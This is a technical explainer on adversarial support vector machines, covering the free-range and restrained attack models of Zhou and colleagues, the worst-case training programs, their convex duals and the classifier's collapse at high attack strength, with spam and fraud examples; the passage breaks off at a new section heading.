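# Support vector machines trained against free-range and restrained attacks

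## Why an ordinary SVM fails when attackers adapt

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts inputs into two classes by fitting a boundary between labelled examples. SVMs have long been used in spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors, which look for hostile network traffic. In each case, people whose inputs are blocked have a reason to alter them until they get through.

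An adversarial SVM accounts for such alterations during training. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) derives two, called AD-SVMs, each based on a different assumption about how far an attacker can change an input. In the free-range attack, the attacker can change every feature of a malicious input to any value within its valid range. In the restrained attack, the attacker can move features only part of the way toward the values of legitimate inputs, because a message or fraud that changes too much no longer serves the attacker's purpose.

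### A spam message as a moving point

A spam filter turns each message into a list of numbers, its feature vector x. In the simplest scheme, each word has one feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if not. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and adds a constant b. The total, w·x + b, is the message's score, and a positive score means "malicious".

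Suppose a filter has learned a weight of 2 for "prize", 1 for "click", and −0.5 for each of five office words: "meeting", "agenda", "minutes", "attached" and "Thursday". Let b be −1. A message containing "prize" and "click" scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the filter blocks it. The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and pastes the five office words at the bottom. The score drops by 2.5, to −0.5, and the filter lets the message through. Geometrically, the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more), and the added words move the message across it.

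Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured the damage this trick can do. They used a naive Bayes filter, a probabilistic method that also produces a linear boundary. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Before any tampering, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 once a simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, also evaded SVMs, with both straight and curved boundaries, on tasks that included detecting malicious PDF files.

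### What the SVM optimises

Each training point x_i has a label y_i, which is +1 for malicious points and −1 for benign ones. If some hyperplane separates the two classes, usually many do, and the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest training points. That distance is the margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so by convention the nearest points have scores of exactly +1 and −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so a wider margin means a shorter w.

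Real data overlap, so the usual "soft-margin" SVM tolerates violations and charges for them. The charge is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It is zero for a point on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows in proportion as the point slides toward the boundary and past it. Training solves

minimise over w, b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),

where the constant C sets how much violations cost relative to a wide margin.

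Every term in that sum comes from past data. This assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, which Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. In the office-word example, the original spam message has a score of 2 and therefore a hinge loss of zero, so the optimiser makes no adjustment for it. The altered message would have a loss of 1.5, but the sum excludes it because it does not exist yet.

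A wide margin offers some slack against tampering, but its width depends on where the training points lay, not on how far a spammer can move a new one. The weights above give ‖w‖ = 2.5 and so a margin of 0.4, whereas the five added words move the message a distance of √5, or about 2.24. How far a spammer can move a message depends on how easily they can add words, which the training objective does not take into account.

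Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that when the training data are not separable, minimising c‖w‖ plus the total hinge loss is the same problem as minimising the hinge loss under the worst disturbance of the data, provided the lengths of the individual displacements add up to at most c. (The usual SVM penalises ‖w‖² instead, but the two match after a change of constant.) An ordinary SVM therefore already trains against a kind of adversary, but this adversary has one budget for the whole training set and can do the most damage by spending it all on a single misclassified point. Spammers alter every message they send. Letting each of m points move by c would take a total budget of mc, and Xu and colleagues regard a penalty on that scale as far too conservative. The equivalent disturbance is also spherical, meaning equally easy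 in every direction, and it applies to both classes. The penalty on ‖w‖ therefore doesn't account for which words a spammer can add, or for the fact that people sending legitimate mail aren't trying to evade the filter.

### Evasion, poisoning and the trouble with retraining

Attacks on a learning system can be grouped by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by planting crafted examples, so that the classifier learns a bad boundary. In an evasion attack, the training data are sound and the boundary is fixed, but the attacker alters a malicious input at test time so that the classifier accepts it as benign. The AD-SVMs address only evasion, which is also easier to carry out because anyone can edit their own message, while poisoning often requires some access to the training data or its labels.

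Retraining a filter on new spam may not end evasion, because spammers can change their messages again. Biggio and colleagues give the example of spammers who write "che4p" for "cheap". The filter's designers add "che4p" to its vocabulary, and the spammers think of something else. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of such a contest with a spammer who could only add words, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to using them. Designers can instead anticipate the alterations before deployment, which requires them to specify what the attacker can do.

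### Training as a game

That statement turns training into a game with two players. The learner commits to a boundary (w, b). The attacker sees it and moves each malicious point x_i by some displacement δ_i, chosen from a set Δ_i of permitted moves. The learner, knowing that this will happen, picks the boundary that leaves the smallest loss afterwards:

minimise over w, b:  ½‖w‖² + C [ Σ_{malicious i} max over δ_i in Δ_i of max(0, 1 − (w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) + Σ_{benign i} max(0, 1 + w·x_i + b) ].

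The inner maximum is simple for a linear classifier. A malicious point's hinge loss never falls when its score goes down, so the attacker's best move is the permitted one that lowers the score most. The learner then applies the ordinary hinge loss to the worst-case score, which is w·x_i + b plus the minimum of w·δ_i over Δ_i. If the spammer in the example can add at most three office words, the message's worst-case score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and its loss is 0.5, compared with zero under the standard SVM. The learner can now reduce the loss by relying less on office words or by raising b, which makes the filter more likely to flag any message, including legitimate mail.

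The set Δ_i encodes all the assumptions about the attack. If it contains only the zero displacement, the problem reduces to the standard SVM. If it is very large, the attacker can move any spam message into the middle of the legitimate mail, and no linear boundary helps much.

A game like this is zero-sum because the attacker gains whatever the learner loses. The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other replies. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) shows that training on the worst-case loss is a special case of this. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi) later classified the 2012 SVM as a simultaneous game, in which neither player sees the other's choice. But the SVM's optimisation problem fits the description of a Stackelberg game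 better, because the inner maximum takes w as given.

### Where the 2012 models came from

Most of the underlying ideas were already known by 2012. Dalvi and colleagues had modeled classification as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and benefits, and had assumed that only malicious inputs can change. Each alteration has a cost to the spammer, who gives up when the total exceeds the value of getting through. An adversary-aware version of their filter brought the number of missed spam messages in the word-adding test back down from 481 to 93. But the method was specific to naive Bayes, and it required each side to know all of the other's parameters.

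In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could find out by experiment. Their spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter, observes which ones the filter blocks, and tries to find the disguise that adds or obscures the fewest words.

Another line of work kept the worst case but dropped the detailed costs. In a 2003 technical report, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis assumed only that each feature of a training point lay within a known interval, so that the point could be anywhere in a box, and minimised the worst loss over the boxes. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied the idea to an SVM whose adversary can set up to K features of each point to zero, as when a spammer stops using a tell-tale word or a camera loses pixels. The inner problem, finding the K most harmful deletions,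 multiplies the adversary's choices by the weights, which makes the combined problem awkward to solve directly. Globerson and Roweis replaced the inner problem with its dual, an equivalent minimisation, and obtained a single convex quadratic program that standard software can solve. Zhou and colleagues used the same technique. However, the adversary in the 2006 model deletes features from benign points as well as malicious ones, which suits a failing camera better than a spammer, who cannot alter other people's mail.

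Brückner and Scheffer objected to the zero-sum premise. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an e-mail provider wants, so training against a purely malicious attacker may prepare a classifier for the wrong attacks. They gave the attacker a separate cost function and compared several versions of the game on four collections of real e-mail, training on old messages and testing on later ones. Among the statistically significant comparisons, the worst-case version beat a regular SVM 50 times and lost 8 times. It won only 9 times and lost 48 times against a version with a more plausible attacker, who only wants a low score and is penalized for changing messages.

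Zhou and colleagues kept the worst-case SVM but made its worst case less extreme. Their limits on movement apply only to malicious points. The constant C_f adjusts these limits for the free-range attack, and C_δ and C_ξ adjust them for the restrained attack. The restrained attack also roughly models the attacker's costs, which earlier worst-case SVMs had left out. None of these pieces is new on its own, but together they keep the training problem convex and give the designer a setting to adjust when the classifier flags too many legitimate points.

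### What the attacker has to know

Zhou and colleagues write that they make "no specific assumptions on the adversary's knowledge of the learning system". They say the free-range attacker needs to know only the valid range of each feature, and the restrained attacker needs some estimate, possibly a poor one, of what benign data look like. Yet their training problem contains an inner maximisation over δ_i for a given w, so the attacker it models responds optimally to the learner's weights, which is hard to do without knowing something about them.

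The two positions are compatible if the inner maximum is treated as an upper bound on the loss, not a prediction of it. An attacker who stays inside Δ_i but does not fully know w can do no more damage than one who does, so the loss the learner counts for each training point is at least as large as the loss any such attacker can cause. Biggio and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect knowledge on similar grounds. They argue that it may be too pessimistic, but that it shows how badly a classifier can do and avoids a defence that depends on secrecy. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the attacker knows, although the formula itself assumes an attacker who knows w. Where real attackers know much less, this assumption makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

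Lowd and Meek's results suggest that this gap in information can be small. When limits on movement apply feature by feature, as in both of the 2012 models, an attacker needs only the sign of each weight to reply perfectly, by lowering the features that count toward "malicious" and raising the others. For continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can estimate the weights themselves to any desired accuracy with a manageable number of queries. They also tested a version for word features on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one of the two filters, a simulated spammer restricted to 1,000 common words typically needed about 10,000 test messages, a small number for someone who sends millions, to find a disguise that changed 12 words. Typical disguises changed about 11 percent more words than the minimum possible. These figures exclude the runs, over a quarter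 for that filter, in which the spammer never found a starting point for the search.

In the restrained model, knowledge of the benign data helps define Δ_i. The learner has to guess a target point x^t that the attacker will move toward, and the limits extend only in that direction. A spammer who imitates some other kind of legitimate mail can leave the permitted region, where the bound no longer covers him. Zhou and colleagues tested this mismatch by training against movement toward the average benign point, then testing on malicious points moved toward randomly chosen benign points.

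## The free-range attack and the SVM trained against it

In the free-range model, each feature j has a smallest valid value, xmin_j, and a largest, xmax_j. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker add to feature j of malicious point i any displacement δ_ij that satisfies

C_f (xmin_j − x_ij) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C_f (xmax_j − x_ij).

The constant C_f ranges from 0, where the point cannot move, to 1, where it can move anywhere in the box of valid values. In between, each feature can move up to a fraction C_f of the distance to either end of its range. If a feature ranges from 0 to 10 and its current value is 8, an attacker with C_f = 0.5 can change it to any value from 4 to 9.

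These limits describe what the attacker can do but not what he wants. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a survey of their own work, Kantarcioglu and Xi explain that they do not model the attacker's utility directly and in effect treat the game as zero-sum within the limits. They illustrate the drawback with an intruder copying stolen data out of a network. He may slow the download to avoid notice, but slowing it to zero would defeat the purpose of the attack. If the valid range of download speeds starts at zero, a free-range attacker with C_f = 1 can still choose zero.

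### Setting the range

Zhou and colleagues suggest the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as the ends of the range for a feature with a Gaussian distribution, about 2.33 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This excludes a few extreme values that would otherwise widen the range and let an attacker change the feature more at the same C_f. Suppose a word makes up at most 2 percent of almost every message but 20 percent of one odd message. If the range ends at 20 percent, a spammer with C_f = 0.1 can raise the word's share from 0 to 2 percent, as high as in almost any real message. If the range ends at 2 percent, the same C_f only allows an increase to 0.2 percent.

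When quantiles set the range, some training values can lie outside it. For these values, both limits on δ_ij have the same sign, so the attacker has to move the feature. With a range of 0 to 10, a value of 12 and C_f = 0.5, the displacement must lie between −6 and −1. If the feature has a negative weight, every allowed move raises the score, so the learner's "worst case" is milder than the unaltered input. Zhou and colleagues note that the quantile range covers most of the data. This is true of each feature separately, but if 57 features were independent, only about 32 percent of points would lie inside the range on all of them. Clipping every value to the range, both in training and in use, removes the problem.

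The box also doesn't account for connections between features. In the web-page data that Zhou and colleagues used, each page's feature vector has length 1, so a page with one feature at 0.9 cannot have another above about 0.44. But the box includes points where many features are at their maximum together, and no web page corresponds to them.

### The attacker's best reply

For a fixed w, the attacker wants to make w·δ_i as small as possible. This is a sum with one term per feature, and each feature has its own limits, so he can treat the features separately. Where w_j is positive, he pushes the feature down as far as he can, to δ_ij = C_f(xmin_j − x_ij). Where w_j is negative, he pushes it up, to δ_ij = C_f(xmax_j − x_ij). Where w_j is zero, the move makes no difference. In all three cases

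w_j δ_ij = C_f [min(w_j xmin_j, w_j xmax_j) − w_j x_ij].

Adding up the features and writing m(w) for Σ_j min(w_j xmin_j, w_j xmax_j) gives the worst-case score:

(1 − C_f) w·x_i + C_f m(w) + b.

m(w) is the value of w·x at the corner of the box where every feature with a positive weight is at its minimum and every feature with a negative weight is at its maximum. The attacked point is (1 − C_f)x_i plus C_f times that corner. The corner depends on w but not on i, so all the malicious points move the same fraction of the way toward the same corner, and the distances between them are multiplied by 1 − C_f.

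In the spam filter from the previous section, "prize" had a weight of 2, "click" a weight of 1, five office words had −0.5 each, and b was −1. Every feature runs from 0 to 1. The corner is a message with all five office words and neither "prize" nor "click", so m(w) = −2.5. The original message has w·x = 3, and its worst-case score is 3(1 − C_f) − 2.5C_f − 1 = 2 − 5.5C_f. It reaches zero at C_f ≈ 0.36. Unlike the spammer in the original example, this attacker also removes the sales pitch, because the model attaches no value to it. (For values of C_f between 0 and 1 he adds and removes fractions of words, which is only an approximation to what a spammer can do with features that are 0 or 1.)

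For spam, it is realistic to assume that every malicious point moves at once, though Xu and colleagues consider this assumption too conservative. The free-range model's assumption that the points all move to a single corner of the feature space is more extreme, because that corner may not resemble any real input.

*Adversarial training* is the general name for fitting a model to attacked inputs, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses a close relative of the free-range SVM, the ℓ∞-robust SVM. There every feature of every training point can move up or down by at most c. The worst move is again to the limit, against the sign of each weight, and it lowers the score by c Σ_j |w_j|. The free-range attack combines a move of this kind with a contraction. If mid_j is the midpoint of feature j's range and r_j is half its width, the worst-case score becomes

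w·[(1 − C_f)x_i + C_f mid] + b − C_f Σ_j r_j |w_j|.

The malicious points first move toward the centre of the box, then all shift by up to C_f r_j in each feature. The last term penalizes the absolute size of each weight, more heavily for features with wide ranges.

### One feature, two points

Take a single feature on [0, 10], with a malicious point at 8 and a benign point at 2. An ordinary SVM puts the threshold halfway, at 5, and calls anything above it malicious. Against that rule the free-range attacker pushes the malicious point toward 0, to 8 − 8C_f. The benign point stays at 2. The halfway threshold is now

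(8 − 8C_f + 2)/2 = 5 − 4C_f.

The gap between the two points is 6 − 8C_f, which reaches zero at C_f = 0.75. Reversing the rule so that low values count as malicious doesn't help, because the attacker would then move the malicious point up from 8, farther from the benign point and on the wrong side of the boundary.

The soft-margin SVM starts to incur hinge loss before the gap closes. For two points, the best choice of b leaves a total hinge loss of max(0, 2 − w(6 − 8C_f)) when w is positive. Minimising ½w² plus C times this loss gives a weight equal to the smaller of C(6 − 8C_f) and 2/(6 − 8C_f). With C = 1, the results are as follows.

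| C_f | Attacked malicious point | Halfway threshold | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 2 | none | 0 |

The weight grows until C_f ≈ 0.57, because the scores have to rise from −1 to +1 across a narrower gap. Beyond that point, a steep slope adds more to the training objective than the violations it prevents would, and the weight falls to zero. The threshold is also no longer unique. At C_f = 0.7, every threshold from −0.1 to 4.5 gives the same objective value, and a threshold of −0.1 flags the entire range as malicious.

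### The convex program

Zhou and colleagues start from the same inner problem, which is bilinear because it contains products of w and δ_i. They replace it with its dual, as Globerson and Roweis had done for deleted features, rather than use the closed form.

The dual rests on a simple bound. Write w as a difference u_i − v_i of two vectors with no negative entries. Since δ_ij is at least C_f(xmin_j − x_ij) and at most C_f(xmax_j − x_ij), every permitted move satisfies

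w·δ_i = u_i·δ_i − v_i·δ_i ≥ Σ_j C_f [u_ij(xmin_j − x_ij) − v_ij(xmax_j − x_ij)].

Each way of splitting w thus gives a limit on how far the attacker can lower the score. Some splits give loose limits, but the duality theorem for linear programs guarantees that the best split gives the exact value. The learner can search for that split in the same minimisation that finds w and b, so the nested problem turns into a single one:

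minimise over w, b, ξ, t, u, v:  ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every training point i,

- ξ_i ≥ 0
- ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i
- t_i ≥ Σ_j C_f [v_ij(xmax_j − x_ij) − u_ij(xmin_j − x_ij)]
- u_i − v_i = ½(1 + y_i) w
- u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0 in every entry.

Here t_i bounds the drop in score that the attacker can cause, and ξ_i is the hinge loss after the attack. The factor ½(1 + y_i) equals 1 for malicious points and 0 for benign ones. The training data are constants, so the constraints are linear and the objective is a convex quadratic, which means standard solvers can find the global minimum.

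To confirm that this agrees with the closed form, fix w and look at one feature of one malicious point. Raising u_ij and v_ij together by one unit leaves their difference unchanged and adds C_f(xmax_j − xmin_j) to the bound, which is never an improvement. The best split therefore has one of the two at zero. If w_j is positive, u_ij = w_j and v_ij = 0, and the feature contributes C_f w_j(x_ij − xmin_j). If w_j is negative, u_ij = 0 and v_ij = −w_j, and it contributes −C_f w_j(xmax_j − x_ij). Both equal C_f [w_j x_ij − min(w_j xmin_j, w_j xmax_j)], so the sum over features is

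t_i = C_f [w·x_i − m(w)].

Subtracting this from w·x_i + b gives the worst-case score found above. For a benign point, u_i and v_i are equal, so the best choice for both is zero, which gives t_i = 0.

### The size of the problem

The program has two auxiliary variables, u and v, for every feature of every training point. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 230 e-mails with 57 features each (10 percent of half of a 4,601-message collection), which requires 2 × 230 × 57 = 26,220 auxiliary variables. They also trained on 3,500 web pages with 254 features each (2 percent of half of 350,000 pages), which requires 1,778,000. Training on the full half of the web pages would have required 88.9 million. Zhou and colleagues do not say why they used such small samples, but the size of the program is a plausible reason.

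Almost all of these variables are redundant. The best split of w has the positive weights in u_i and the negative weights, with their signs reversed, in v_i, and this is the same for every malicious point. One number m_j per feature can do the work of all of them:

minimise over w, b, m, ξ:  ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to

- m_j ≤ w_j xmin_j and m_j ≤ w_j xmax_j for every feature j
- ξ_i ≥ 1 − [(1 − C_f) w·x_i + C_f Σ_j m_j + b] for malicious points
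- ξ_i ≥ 1 + w·x_i + b for benign points
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for all points.

With n training points and d features, this problem has n + 2d + 1 variables, or 345 for the e-mails and 4,009 for the web pages. One can also substitute the closed form into the hinge loss and minimise over w and b alone. The loss is still convex because m(w) is concave, and the e-mail problem then has only 58 variables.

Globerson and Roweis's program has a similar number of variables, on the order of nd, compared with n + d for a standard SVM. They considered it practical for n and d of around a thousand because each constraint involves few of the variables. The free-range SVM can share one set of multipliers across all points because the attacker moves every point toward the same corner of the box. Globerson and Roweis could not do this because the K most harmful deletions depend on which features each message contains.

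### Available software

Zhou and colleagues wrote their AD-SVMs in CVX, a Matlab package that accepts a convex program in roughly its mathematical form and passes it to a solver. For comparison, they ran ordinary SVMs in Weka, a data-mining toolkit.

A public Python library, adlib, covers the same field but may not include the free-range SVM. The README of the Computational Economics Research Lab's *Adversarial Machine Learning Library (AML)* (2016) describes "a set of learner and adversary modules" under the permissive MIT licence, but does not name the learners. The README of a separate project, *LID SVM*, links to adlib for the code of three attack algorithms, which is evidence that adlib contains attacks but does not show whether it contains this defence. The library is also old. It requires CVXPY (a Python counterpart of CVX) in versions 0.4 to 0.4.11, and its developers last updated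 it in October 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *Game-Theoretic Adversarial Machine Learning Library*. Anyone who wants to use it for the 2012 model would first need to check the source files for the constraints above.

The compact program is short enough to write directly in a current version of CVXPY. Ordinary SVM software can sometimes solve it too. The method is to guess the sign of each weight, move every malicious training point a fraction C_f of the way to the matching corner, and train a standard SVM on the result. If the trained weights have the guessed signs, the solution is also optimal for the free-range problem, because the standard SVM minimises the loss against one particular corner, and that loss is never higher than the free-range loss and equals it at the trained weights.

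If the learned signs don't match the guessed ones, repeating the procedure with the new signs may never converge. In the one-feature example with C_f = 0.8, guessing a positive weight moves the malicious point to 1.6, below the benign point at 2, so the SVM learns a negative weight, while guessing a negative weight moves the malicious point to 9.6, so the SVM learns a positive one. The correct weight is w = 0.

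### Collapse to a constant classifier

A classifier with w = 0 gives every input the same score, b, and so the same label. At C_f = 1, the free-range SVM can do no better than this useless rule if all the benign training points lie in the box.

To prove it, set C_f = 1 in the worst-case score. The term containing x_i vanishes, and every malicious point has the same worst-case score, s = m(w) + b. Since m(w) is the lowest value of w·x anywhere in the box, every benign training point has a score of at least s and a hinge loss of at least max(0, 1 + s). With n₊ malicious and n₋ benign points, the training objective is therefore at least

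½‖w‖² + C [n₊ max(0, 1 − s) + n₋ max(0, 1 + s)].

The constant classifier with w = 0 and b = s has an objective equal to the second term. Any nonzero w therefore gives a higher objective than some constant classifier, so the optimum must have w = 0.

Only b remains to be chosen. If most points are malicious, b = 1 minimizes the loss and the classifier flags everything. If most are benign, the minimum is at b = −1 and it flags nothing. With equal numbers, every b from −1 to 1 gives the same loss. When the classifier puts every point in one class, its accuracy is that class's share of the test data, however strong the attack. Zhou and colleagues' results show this pattern at high values of C_f.

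The collapse usually begins before C_f = 1, as it did at 0.75 in the one-feature example. In general, it occurs if the free-range limits, applied to the average malicious training point, would let an attacker move it onto the average benign one. Then for any w, the average worst-case score of the malicious points is no higher than the average score of the benign points. The hinge loss is at least 1 minus the worst-case score for a malicious point and at least 1 plus the score for a benign one, so with n points in each class, the total is at least 2n. The constant classifier with b = 0 achieves 2n, and any nonzero w adds ½‖w‖² to the objective.

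The converse also holds for classes of equal size. If the class averages differ in even one feature by more than the attacker can cover, a small weight on that feature lowers the training objective below that of the constant classifier. When the classes are unequal in size, the classifier still collapses to a constant if the attacker can cover the difference in every feature, but it may collapse before then.

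A designer can check this before training. For each feature, the designer divides the gap between the two class averages by the distance from the malicious average to the end of the range on the benign side. The largest of these ratios is the C_f at which the attack can move the malicious average to the benign average in every feature. In the one-feature example it is (8 − 2)/(8 − 0) = 0.75. For a word that makes up 0.5 percent of the average spam message and 0.05 percent of the average legitimate one, with a minimum of zero, it is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. One word that is common in spam and almost absent from legitimate mail can thus prevent the collapse until C_f is high. The SVM's constant C does not appear in the condition, so tuning it cannot prevent the collapse.

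Zhou and colleagues point out that C_f can take a separate value for each feature, to reflect which features an attacker can change. If the spammer in the earlier example must keep "prize" and "click", C_f is zero for those two words, and the message's worst-case score is 2 − 2.5C_f, where C_f now applies only to the office words. The score stays positive until C_f reaches 0.8, compared with 0.36 before. When the classes are the same size, one fixed feature whose average differs between them is enough to rule out a constant classifier, whatever the C_f values of the other features. But the feature has to be fixed in practice. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" keeps his sales pitch and still brings the count for "prize" to zero.

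## The restrained attack and the SVM trained against it

The free-range model leaves out what an attacker loses by changing an input, so it allows the intruder in the previous section to slow his download to zero, which would end his own theft. Real attackers stop before that point. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a thief with a stolen credit card. By spending less, he can make a purchase look more like one of the owner's, but he also makes less profit. They call the value of an input to the attacker its "malicious utility" and assume it falls as the input moves away from its original position.

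In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) illustrate what happens without such a limit. They took a spam email warning readers that someone had compromised their account, and turned it into a vector with the language model BERT. They then calculated the loss for two disguised versions, assuming an attacker who only wants to evade a linear classifier. The loss was 0.869 for a rewording that kept the warning and 0.443 for a string of meaningless letters. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send the meaningless letters, even though they can't trick anyone, and a classifier trained against him would learn to detect messages that no spammer has a reason to write.

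Benfield and colleagues exclude the gibberish by requiring a minimum cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) between the disguised message and the original. The rewording has a similarity of 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 separates them. The restrained attack of 2012 only limits how far each feature can move toward a benign target and includes no measure of meaning.

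### The target point

For each malicious point x_i, the attacker picks a target x^t_i. The ideal target disguises the point best for the least loss of utility, but Zhou and colleagues note that finding it often requires detailed knowledge of the feature space and sometimes of the classifier. They suggest three easier choices: the estimated centroid (average) of the benign data, a benign point the attacker has observed, or an artificial point drawn from his estimate of the benign distribution.

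The learner has to make the same choice for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues used the centroid and report similar results with randomly chosen benign points.

The centroid can be a poor target for modeling attacks when benign data fall into separate groups. If half of a company's legitimate mail is short notes and half is long reports, the centroid describes a medium-length message that hardly anyone writes. Medium-length spam already matches the centroid on that feature, so the attack model keeps its length fixed. The SVM is therefore not trained against a spammer who shortens such a message to resemble the notes.

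Benfield and colleagues let the attacker move in any direction, rather than toward a fixed target, as long as the message stays similar enough to the original. On e-mails and product reviews written after the training data, this restriction gave better results on average than an unrestricted attacker. But their training problem is not convex, so an algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best one. The restrained SVM avoids this by fixing the target in advance, which keeps its problem convex.

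### The limit on movement

Zhou and colleagues start by requiring that no feature moves farther than the distance to its target:

|δ_ij| ≤ |x^t_ij − x_ij|.

They then add a tighter bound:

0 ≤ (x^t_ij − x_ij)δ_ij ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|)) (x^t_ij − x_ij)².

The left-hand inequality makes δ_ij point toward the target, because a product of two numbers with opposite signs would be negative. The right-hand one is easier to read as a fraction of the distance. When x_ij and x^t_ij differ, dividing everything by (x^t_ij − x_ij)² gives

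0 ≤ δ_ij / (x^t_ij − x_ij) ≤ a_ij, where a_ij = C_ξ(1 − C_δ r_ij) and r_ij = |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|).

Here a_ij is the largest fraction of the distance to its target that the feature can move, and r_ij is the relative gap between the feature's current value and its target. This gap runs from 0, when the two values are equal, to 1, when they have opposite signs or exactly one of them is zero.

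C_δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much the relative gap reduces the allowed fraction. The gap has no effect at C_δ = 0, while at C_δ = 1 the allowed fraction falls by as much as the relative gap rises. A smaller C_δ therefore describes an attacker who will sacrifice more utility to evade the classifier.

C_ξ, also between 0 and 1, multiplies every allowed fraction by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues introduced it for data whose two classes lie close together. If a malicious value is 8 and its target is 7, the relative gap is only 1/15, so even C_δ = 1 lets the attacker cover 93 percent of the distance. They considered allowing C_δ to exceed 1 but chose to add C_ξ as a simpler control. (A C_δ above 1 could also make the bound impossible to satisfy. With C_δ = 1.5 and a relative gap of 0.8, the upper limit is negative while the lower limit is zero.) They consider it enough to tune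 one of the two constants and leave the other at 1. Like C_f, C_ξ can have a different value for each feature.

Suppose the thief would like to charge $800 to a card whose owner typically spends $200. In hundreds of dollars, the malicious point is at 8 and the target at 2, so the relative gap is 6/10 = 0.6. With C_ξ = 1, the constants have these effects:

- At C_δ = 1 the allowed fraction is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The point moves by up to 2.4 and reaches 5.6, a charge of $560.
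- At C_δ = 0.5 the allowed fraction is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The point moves by up to 4.2 and reaches 3.8, a charge of $380.
- At C_δ = 0 the allowed fraction is 1, and the thief can match the owner's $200.

Halving C_ξ halves these movements, so at C_δ = 1 and C_ξ = 0.5 the thief only gets down to $680.

Zhou and colleagues write that |δ_ij| becomes smaller as the target gets farther away. This is true of the allowed fraction but not always of the distance moved. For a malicious value of 8 and C_δ = 1, the largest possible move is 0.9 when the target is 7, rises to about 2.7 when the target is 3.3, and then falls to 2.4 for a target of 2 and zero for a target of 0.

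### The worst-case score

The bound limits each feature separately, so the attacker can again choose his best move one feature at a time. Moving feature j a fraction λ of the way to the target changes the score by λ w_j(x^t_ij − x_ij). If this is negative, he moves as far as he can, to λ = a_ij. If it is positive, he leaves the feature alone. The worst-case score is therefore

w·x_i + b − Σ_j a_ij max(0, w_j(x_ij − x^t_ij)).

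Each term in the sum is a non-negative constant times the larger of zero and a linear function of w, so the hinge loss of the worst-case score is still convex.

The free-range attack pushes all malicious points toward a single corner of the box of valid values, whereas the restrained attack moves different features of different points. The attacker adds office words to a spam message that has fewer than the target, but leaves them in a message that has more, because removing them would raise its score. The bound always allows a point to stay where it is, so the worst-case score can never be higher than the original one. In the free-range model, it could be higher for values outside the quantile range.

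### The dual and the training program

Zhou and colleagues derive their program through the dual, as they did for the free-range attack. They collect the right-hand side of the bound into a constant,

e_ij = C_ξ (1 − C_δ |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|)) (x^t_ij − x_ij)²,

so that the product (x^t_ij − x_ij)δ_ij has to lie between 0 and e_ij. Now write each weight as

w_j = (v_ij − u_ij)(x^t_ij − x_ij), with u_ij and v_ij both at least zero.

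Multiplying by δ_ij shows that w_jδ_ij equals v_ij − u_ij times that same product. The v_ij part is never negative, and the u_ij part is never below −u_ij e_ij. Adding up the features, the attacker cannot lower the score by more than Σ_j e_ij u_ij. As before, the learner finds the best u and v and the boundary in one minimisation:

minimise over w, b, ξ, t, u, v:  ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every training point i,

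- ξ_i ≥ 0
- ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i
- t_i ≥ Σ_j e_ij u_ij
- (v_ij − u_ij)(x^t_ij − x_ij) = ½(1 + y_i) w_j for every feature j
- u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0 in every entry.

For benign points, t_i is again zero. For a malicious point whose values all differ from the target's, the best choice of u_ij is |w_j| / |x^t_ij − x_ij| when moving toward the target lowers the score, and zero otherwise. Feature j then adds a_ij|w_j||x^t_ij − x_ij| to t_i in the first case and nothing in the second, which agrees with the closed form. In the credit card example with C_δ = 1 and a weight of 1, e is 0.4 × 36 = 14.4 and u is 1/6, so t is 2.4, which is the distance the thief can move.

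### The position of zero

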